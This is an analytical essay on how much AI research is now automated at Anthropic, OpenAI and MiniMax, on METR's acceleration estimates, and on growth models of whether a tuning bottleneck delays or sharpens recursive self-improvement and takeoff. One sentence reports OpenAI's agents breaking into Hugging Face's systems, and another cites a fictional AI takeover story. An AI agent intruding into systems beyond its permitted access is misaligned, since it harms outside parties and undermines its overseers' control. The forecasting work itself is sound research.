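Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar job, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

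The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. It shows that models became far better within a year at optimizing code against a metric people fixed in advance. But the correctness checks presumably rule out most changes to what the small model learns, so the task measures programming skill more than the ability to choose a learning rate or a data mixture.

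### Diagnosis and judgement inside Anthropic

Anthropic's other examples are closer to the kind of diagnosis that the argument about tuning relies on. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic considers two to three days normal for such work. A crash is easier to notice than the kind of silent fault that affected about 9,000 of Li's experiments. Still, this was a real training system, and Claude did most of the diagnosis.

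Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation, such as one into why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

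The test used moments when Anthropic's staff had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Which result matters more depends on how often researchers go wrong. A second opinion from Claude could be useful even if following it every time would make the work worse.

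In a third project, agents based on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share of a gap that they closed,

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Tuning a successor faces the same obstacle.

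### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the top three levels. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL5, AI would also identify the problem, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution.

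Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in the lowest tier. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. Using a second model guards against some errors, but not against a bias that both models share, such as a tendency to overestimate Claude's contribution.

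The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the border between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement would have moved them all across it in a few months. The percentage also doesn't show which tasks moved, so the work Claude leads could include choosing many of the settings for large training runs, or none of them.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

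OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so those tasks weren't fully automated. OpenAI doesn't separate small corrections from rescues, and the figure leaves out failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents would have failed without help.

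In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rising success rates, but the choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's rates cover the tasks its researchers chose to delegate and exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, the success rate would rise even if the agent stayed the same.

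OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs have increased notably, while high-level planning remains a very small fraction. Measuring by amount of text probably understates planning, because a decision to change the training method takes one sentence but can take thousands of lines of code to carry out. Still, the results are consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

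Monitoring and repairing training runs is the part of this work closest to tuning. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's developers had already used early versions of an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, to find bugs during that model's own training. On several OpenAI teams, fewer researchers now attend sessions where colleagues help troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. This is consistent with agents making experiments easier to set up and supervise, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

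### MiniMax M2.7

The Chinese company MiniMax released its M2.7 model in March 2026 and described it as "deeply participating in its own evolution". MiniMax (2026) claims that the model can handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of the company's reinforcement-learning team. People sometimes overstate this as a claim that M2.7 did 30% to 50% of its own training work. In the workflow MiniMax describes, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes bugs. People step in for critical decisions. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured the percentage.

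The agent also makes what MiniMax calls "subtle yet key changes" to experiment configurations. These could include changes to hyperparameters, but MiniMax gives no example.

MiniMax's detailed example of autonomous improvement involves sampling parameters rather than training hyperparameters. M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's programming performance. In each round it analysed failures, changed the scaffold, ran an evaluation and decided whether to keep the change. It searched for the best combination of sampling parameters, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. It also wrote better working instructions and added a check for endless loops. Performance on MiniMax's internal evaluations rose by 30%.

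Sampling parameters apply when a finished model produces text, so trying a new value doesn't require training the model again. The search was therefore an outer loop without a training run inside it, like the tuning of how widely AlphaGo searched for moves. MiniMax doesn't mention testing the changes on tasks that hadn't guided them, so after 100 rounds of keeping whatever scored better, some of the 30% improvement could be luck.

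M2.7 did have to train models in a second test, which used 22 machine-learning competitions small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Over three 24-hour attempts, it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax says these competitions cover virtually all stages of machine-learning work. The results are reasonable evidence that M2.7 can tune small systems when it has a clear score to improve, but the models it trained could not serve as its successor.

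### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents contribute as much as the companies suggest, new models should be improving faster. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. But the blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

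Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

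Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central estimate is therefore closer to the one in Anthropic's system card than the headlines about a doubling suggest. But the uncertainty is wide enough that AI's contribution could be above or below twofold, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

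Lorica reports that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be the tasks on which models improve fastest.

Staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR has good reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026), a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it would be consistent with a twofold increase in progress, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's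 law. Anthropic says human code review has already become such a limit. Whether the gains compound from one model to the next depends on how much of the process stays slow.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR did not find significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far that tuning is not holding back progress at a leading company, but readers can't check how METR reached its finding. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Details of how Claude takes part in tuning would presumably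 be redacted for the same reason.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes McCandlish as saying METR concluded that "AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Together with the estimated acceleration, this suggests that a step AI can't do alone, as tuning might be, need not stop progress from speeding up, because people can still do that step and AI can make them faster at it.

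### Decisions that people still make

The companies give similar accounts of what they leave to people. Anthropic says people are still better at picking important problems, judging whether a result is reliable and recognizing when to give up on an approach. Lim and colleagues found a similar weakness in post-training agents, which rarely abandoned their first strategy. At OpenAI, people also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Scaling a recipe commits a large amount of compute to settings that developers have tested only in smaller runs, so people must judge whether those runs are reliable.

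People may keep making some of these decisions even if an AI could make them well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened its safeguards. Nobody would want the model in training to make that decision, however good its judgement was. A company might also require a person to approve the settings of a very expensive run, even if an agent had chosen them all correctly. Human approval of a training configuration is therefore weak evidence that the AI could not have written it.

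## What growth models say about a step that stays slow

If AI agents take over most of AI research but people still do the tuning, research as a whole will speed up less than the agents' part of it. Growth models can estimate the difference from a few inputs, but nobody has measured those inputs well, and modest changes in them can change the forecast from runaway acceleration to a slowdown.

### A step that takes a tenth of the time

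Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 10 of which go to tuning, and AI makes everything except the tuning 20 times as fast. The other 90 days shrink to 4.5, so the project takes 14.5 days and runs about 6.9 times as fast as before. Even if AI did the other work instantly, the ten days of tuning would remain, so the project could never run more than 10 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law,

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s),

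where f is the share of the time that stays slow and s is the speed-up of everything else.

In the faster project, tuning takes up 69% of the time. Speeding up the other work from 20 to 40 times its original speed would raise the overall speed-up only to 8.2 times. Making tuning twice as fast instead would raise it to 10.5 times. A company in this position would have a strong reason to speed up tuning, so the slow share may not stay at 10% for long.

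Amdahl's law can also be used to estimate how much of the work stayed slow. If Anthropic's most capable internal model made its users 12 times as productive, as they told METR, and overall progress had only doubled, about 45% of the work would not have sped up. Tuning could be part of that 45%, but so could code review or waiting for training runs to finish.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs every step in a fixed proportion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a model where people move to the tasks that AI can't do. With unlimited AI, research capacity can reach at most

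L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the amount of human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution σ, here between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is close to zero, the limit is 10 times what people could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. A team that could make up for mediocre tuning with better data, for example, would lose much less to a tuning bottleneck.

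Even the limit of 10 may be too high for tuning. It assumes that every researcher moves to the remaining tasks, but ten times as many people can't make a training run finish sooner.

### Why acceleration depends on the returns to research

Amdahl's law gives a single speed-up, but in recursive self-improvement the speed-up could grow with each round, depending on how fast good ideas become harder to find.

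Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard equation for this. With S for the quality of AI software and R for the research effort at any moment, it is

dS/dt = θ × S^φ × R^λ.

Here θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts.

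Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(φ + λ − 1), which rises as software improves only if φ + λ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, that is the same as requiring

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

The return to research, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles once. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

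*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Doubling its efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months, after which the same hardware can run two such AIs. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two AIs finish the next doubling in 1.5 months, and four AIs finish the one after that in about 1.1 months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down although the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

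Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, if parallel work causes no losses. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. With r = 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With r = 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current yearly progress from software and hardware together. Returns below 1 can still allow a period of fast progress.

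### Estimates of the returns

In their report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimate r from historical data. They compare how fast algorithms have become more efficient with how fast research effort has grown, usually measured by the number of researchers. For image recognition, they cite the research organization Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. For algorithms in general, a rougher comparison with the number of programmers and computer-science graduates gives about 4.

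These figures mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining and entirely new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each could plausibly double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, so some of what is credited to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments.

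The final range includes values above and below 1, so the data don't settle whether progress would accelerate. The adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to change the answer. Eth and Davidson put the probability of accelerating progress on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, though they hesitate to give a number at all. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that such an acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten.

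The estimates also assume that AI has automated every task in AI research and development. Eth and Davidson count hyperparameters as part of the software that AI would improve. If people still had to do the tuning, this assumption would be false, and research effort would stop rising in proportion to software quality.

To combine the two models, suppose a human step limits research to 10 times its original speed, as in the Amdahl example, and research has reached that limit. Each further doubling of software quality still takes more work than the last, but research can no longer speed up, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last, whereas with full automation it would take 29% less time. A fixed limit on research speed eventually slows progress for any value of r.

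### Labour and compute as joint inputs

A shortage of compute could limit research in the same way. AI might supply unlimited research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists often describe two such inputs with a constant-elasticity formula, here with equal weights:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is research output, K is compute and L is research labour. The elasticity of substitution σ now measures how easily labour can replace compute.

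One unit of each input gives one unit of output. If research labour then rises to 100 units and σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98, so a hundredfold rise in labour doesn't quite double output. This is the same calculation as in Amdahl's law when half of the work stays slow, and no amount of labour could raise output above 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and the same increase in labour raises output tenfold.

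| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

The table shows that an elasticity (σ) slightly below 1 hardly affects an acceleration at first but eventually stops it, while an elasticity of 0.5 stops it almost at once.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses whether estimates of ρ from other industries apply to AI research. These estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. They imply a maximum speed for AI software progress of between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

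Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but forecasts of AI acceleration extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms let AI researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, and researchers can test an idea on a small model first, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

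These are good reasons to doubt that the industrial figures apply to AI, but they don't provide a better figure. Forethought thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because a limit below 30 times the current speed seems implausible to it after conversations with AI researchers. Anyone who finds a lower limit plausible can reject that range. The note gives a "very tentative" 10% to 40% chance that AI raises effective training compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without extra hardware.

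### Why two estimates from the same data conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in total, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose inputs to minimize their costs, the amount of compute they use per employee should respond to prices according to

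ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of employees, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. If σ is 2, for instance, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute makes companies use about 2% more compute per employee.

The estimated elasticity was 2.58. With that value, a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply output by about 35 in the equal-weights formula. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models instead of just any compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

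The results conflict because the price of a calculation fell sharply while the largest models grew even faster. If compute is measured in calculations, its price fell relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that it appears to be a good substitute for labour. If it is measured in large experiments, its price rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that labour couldn't replace it.

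The data are too weak to show which of these versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is an input in the second version. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't affect the first estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

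Historical evidence counts against the more pessimistic version. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the preceding decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If researchers needed such experiments to make algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

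In this model, whether acceleration on fixed hardware is plausible depends on the version used. With σ above 1, progress accelerates if φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With σ below 1, it accelerates only if φ alone exceeds 1. That would mean a constant number of human researchers is already enough to make progress accelerate, which they find fairly implausible.

### Better judgement and the cost of the remaining trials

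Tuning needs both labour and compute. An AI that thinks faster saves only the time between trials. Better judgement can reduce the number of trials, as TPE did compared with random search, but each remaining trial still takes compute and time.

Suppose a developer tunes a model with 20 proxy runs of two days each, one after another, and then trains the full model for 60 days. The process takes 100 days. An AI that needed only five proxy runs would shorten it to 70 days, making it about 1.4 times as fast. An AI with perfect judgement would need no proxy runs and make it 1.7 times as fast. The developer could instead run all 20 proxies at once and finish in 62 days, but this would use just as much compute, and no trial could build on the results of another.

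The possible saving in compute depends on which work counts as tuning. In the GPT-3 test of μP, eliminating every tuning trial would have reduced total compute by less than 7%. If tuning includes experiments of all kinds, and these use 90% of research compute, better judgement could save much more. A company that could learn the same things from a tenth of its experiments would need only 19% of its former compute. Even perfect judgement could not save more than 90%, because the final training runs use the other 10%.

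The value of σ for tuning depends partly on how well small runs predict the right settings for large ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version as a factor x. If researchers can extrapolate from experiments that use a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000, and the same hardware allows 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. But an AI that kept finding better scaling rules would keep raising x, which would allow more useful experiments without new hardware.

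The full training run is harder to avoid. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 25% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each run is only 10% shorter, the total is 20 months. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs instead of making models more capable, so Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an acceleration but probably not prevent it. They concede that the gains may not be large enough both to shorten runs and to improve models. The calculation also assumes that the settings for each run are right the first time, and a failed run would add its full length to the total.

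### A toy search in which trials are free

The models so far describe smooth growth. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav asks whether an AI that searches for better versions of itself would improve in jumps. The model represents possible optimization algorithms as points on a grid with one to eight dimensions. A program for generating artificial mountain landscapes gives each point a value for how good its algorithm is, so neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

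The AI starts at a random point and repeats three steps:

1. Its resources grow by 0.1%. Its intelligence is the value of its current point (at least 1) multiplied by its resources.
2. It compares the adjacent points and moves to the best one if that is an improvement.
3. It searches a box around its position and moves to the best point inside. The number of points in the box grows roughly with the square of its intelligence.

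The box produces the jumps. Once the AI reaches a local peak, no point in the box is better, so its intelligence grows only with its resources. But the box slowly expands and at some point includes the slope of a higher peak. The AI moves there at once and its intelligence rises sharply, which enlarges the box, and the larger box may contain a still higher peak. In one run, intelligence went from 11 to 247 in three steps and then grew by 0.1% per step. In another, a single late jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent.

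Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first step. The jumps seemed to come later and be larger in bigger search spaces, but niplav tried each combination of settings only once.

For tuning, the least realistic assumption is that the AI can test every point in the box in a single step. In five dimensions, an AI with an intelligence of 100 searches a box of about 250,000 algorithms. If each test were a five-minute training run, one step would take more than two years on one processor. The AI also sees the true value of every algorithm, so noise never misleads it and it never has to choose a metric. A model in which each trial took time would show long waits before the jumps and might show fewer jumps.

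The landscape may also be unrealistic. The program gives most points a middling value, while niplav expects most possible learning algorithms to be worthless and a few to be extremely good. niplav later commented that they no longer endorsed the post very much. The model shows how jumps could arise from gradual growth in search ability, but not how likely such jumps are in practice.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

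Cunningham and colleagues put current data into a model of the whole loop. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This is a stricter test than whether AI currently speeds up research, so METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

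In their model, the loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year in the data, so the ratio is 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In these units, the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

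There is almost no direct evidence on that number. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes tasks that people do, which are only part of research, so both problems make the true value lower.

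Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but other reasonable inputs can reverse it. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do expect the effect to be growing. They also list an estimate, covering every part of development, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using this instead of a threefold rise, and leaving everything else the same, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the current effect. However, research inputs may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

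The calculation treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity. In an extension that fits tuning better, overall efficiency A depends on two components, and AI can improve only one of them:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If two components, A₁ and A₂, are equal at first and AI makes A₂ ten times as good, overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. However much A₂ improves, efficiency can never more than double while A₁ stays the same. Growth therefore surges only until A₁ becomes the bottleneck. If people had to tune one part of the pipeline by hand, progress on the rest could look like the start of self-sustaining acceleration and then stall.

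A spurt can also end because the component that AI improves has a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time or money, as in optimizing code, and less where checking takes more, as in choosing an architecture.

In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the same problem reported labour costs of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result came from a single run, so a different model or set-up might have kept improving for longer.

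## Whether a bottleneck delays takeoff, slows it or makes it sharper

Forecasts of takeoff would differ even if everyone agreed that people must tune AI systems until AGI exists. Takeoff could start late and then be sudden, because AI would already be able to do almost everything else. It could be gradual if simpler tools take over the tuning little by little. It could also be slow throughout, because each successor needs a long and expensive training run, however good its settings are.

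### A late start followed by a jump

In his early writing, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to start late. In 2007 he described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes him denying that a seed AI could avoid the problem of general intelligence by "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He thought it would benefit from modifying itself only once it had some intelligence, and that true recursive self-improvement would come after general intelligence. The argument about tuning reaches a similar conclusion.

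Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky, but in 2022 he described how a late start could lead to a jump. In his account, an early AI can improve some parts of its own design but depends on people for the rest, so its gains come quickly at first and then shrink. Once it can improve enough of the parts, each improvement makes the next one easier, and progress accelerates without human help. If tuning were the last missing part, a modest advance in tuning could be enough to start this acceleration. By then, AI might already write the code and run the experiments, with access to large data centres.

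This account holds only if AI becomes good at tuning suddenly. If it improved gradually, mediocre tuners would already save people some of the work. The tuners tested so far vary widely in quality, from random search to agents that can rewrite a training script. A sudden jump is therefore most plausible if the strong form of the argument is true and general intelligence itself arrives suddenly.

One defender of Yudkowsky's position argued that we should expect AI research abilities to arrive suddenly, because humans did not evolve separate abilities for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, yet all of these fields appeared within a few centuries. An AI that can do one science as well as a human should therefore be able to do the others too. On this view, an AI that learned to tune a whole pipeline would become good at the rest of AI research at about the same time, which would make the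 jump larger. So far, though, AI research skills have arrived unevenly, with engineering well ahead of judgement in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

Another defender said he expected a jump whether or not AI improved itself. He thought AI might cross a threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, and that self-improvement might matter only later. A bottleneck at tuning would not rule out his forecast, since human developers could tune the system that crosses the threshold.

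### Small differences in tuning beyond the threshold

A participant in a related forum discussion argued that small differences in tuning could have enormous effects once an AI crosses the threshold to general intelligence. The world contains a lot of useful information about how to think, mixed with far more that is useless. Only an AI above the threshold can tell them apart and use what it learns to improve how it learns, so a small initial advantage keeps growing.

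The participant compared this to two pupils who score 98% and 100% on a test. The slightly more curious one reads more and chooses better books, and after many years the difference between them is vast. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if one AI improves its ability to learn by 1% a day and another by 1.1%, the faster one is 2.7 times as capable after 1,000 days, assuming improvements don't become harder to find. The participant admitted that the comparison with humans might be misleading and that the change could be gradual.

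Slight tuning errors have a small effect in current language models. This is only weak evidence against the threshold argument, because that argument is about systems that get better at learning as they learn.

If the argument is right, tuning is also harder. Two sets of hyperparameters could look equally good in small runs below the threshold but produce very different systems above it, so developers would need full-size trials to tell them apart. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a longer delay as well as a larger jump.

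*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story by gwern, describes an AI takeover that starts when a researcher reruns an evolutionary AutoML search because a reviewer asked for error bars.

### Automation piece by piece

Christiano expects AI to become superhuman at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. He guessed that AI would overtake people in something like 15% to 60% of other tasks before it did so in AI research, a range he said he had made up. He expects people to keep contributing to the parts of AI research where AI is weaker. He also expects progress to speed up continuously, over years rather than decades, without any single step triggering the acceleration.

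He also predicted that AI would do this research by trying many things, taking small steps and relying heavily on human oversight. Four years later, this is a good description of agents such as Karpathy's.

Another of Christiano's predictions may soon be testable. He expects that when AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and most likely about a trillion. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may be close to that doubling, but the industry as a whole may not be.

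Eric Drexler also expects piecemeal automation. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* (AI Prospects), he gives the example of gradients, which researchers once had to derive by hand for each type of neural network. Software took over this work, which let far more people build such networks. Hyperparameter tuning has followed a similar path.

Drexler adds that specialized tools could together cover the whole research process, even if no single tool is general. Coordinating them would be one more task to automate. If he is right, a pipeline could tune itself before any one system was generally intelligent. This would contradict the strong form of the argument about tuning, unless the whole collection of tools counts as an AGI. We can't settle this by looking at today's collections, because broadly knowledgeable language models coordinate them.

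Automating research one step at a time doesn't guarantee gradual acceleration. Drexler writes that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would bring a revolution. Suppose research consists of ten equally long steps, and automation makes a step 20 times as fast. Automating one step speeds up the whole process by about 10%. Automating the ninth raises the overall speed from 4.2 to 6.9 times the original, and automating the tenth nearly triples it, to 20 times. The speed rises more smoothly if AI can do half of the last step before it can do the rest. The effect of a tuning bottleneck therefore depends on how much of the tuning AI can do before it can do all of it.

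### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that AI assistants will take over hyperparameters and configurations, and he still doesn't expect a fast takeoff. He calls his forecast "lossy self-improvement". AI becomes central to developing AI, but friction uses up much of the gain, so progress over the next few years looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he describes three kinds of friction:

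- **Narrow goals.** Agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other things.
- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone for 300. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas.
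- **Competition for resources.** People at AI companies decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of it to an unsupervised system.

Lambert also recalls that AutoML, which excited people during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, never changed his job. His experience is a fair reason to be wary of hype, but language-model agents have since done things that AutoML could not, such as finding bugs in a training run.

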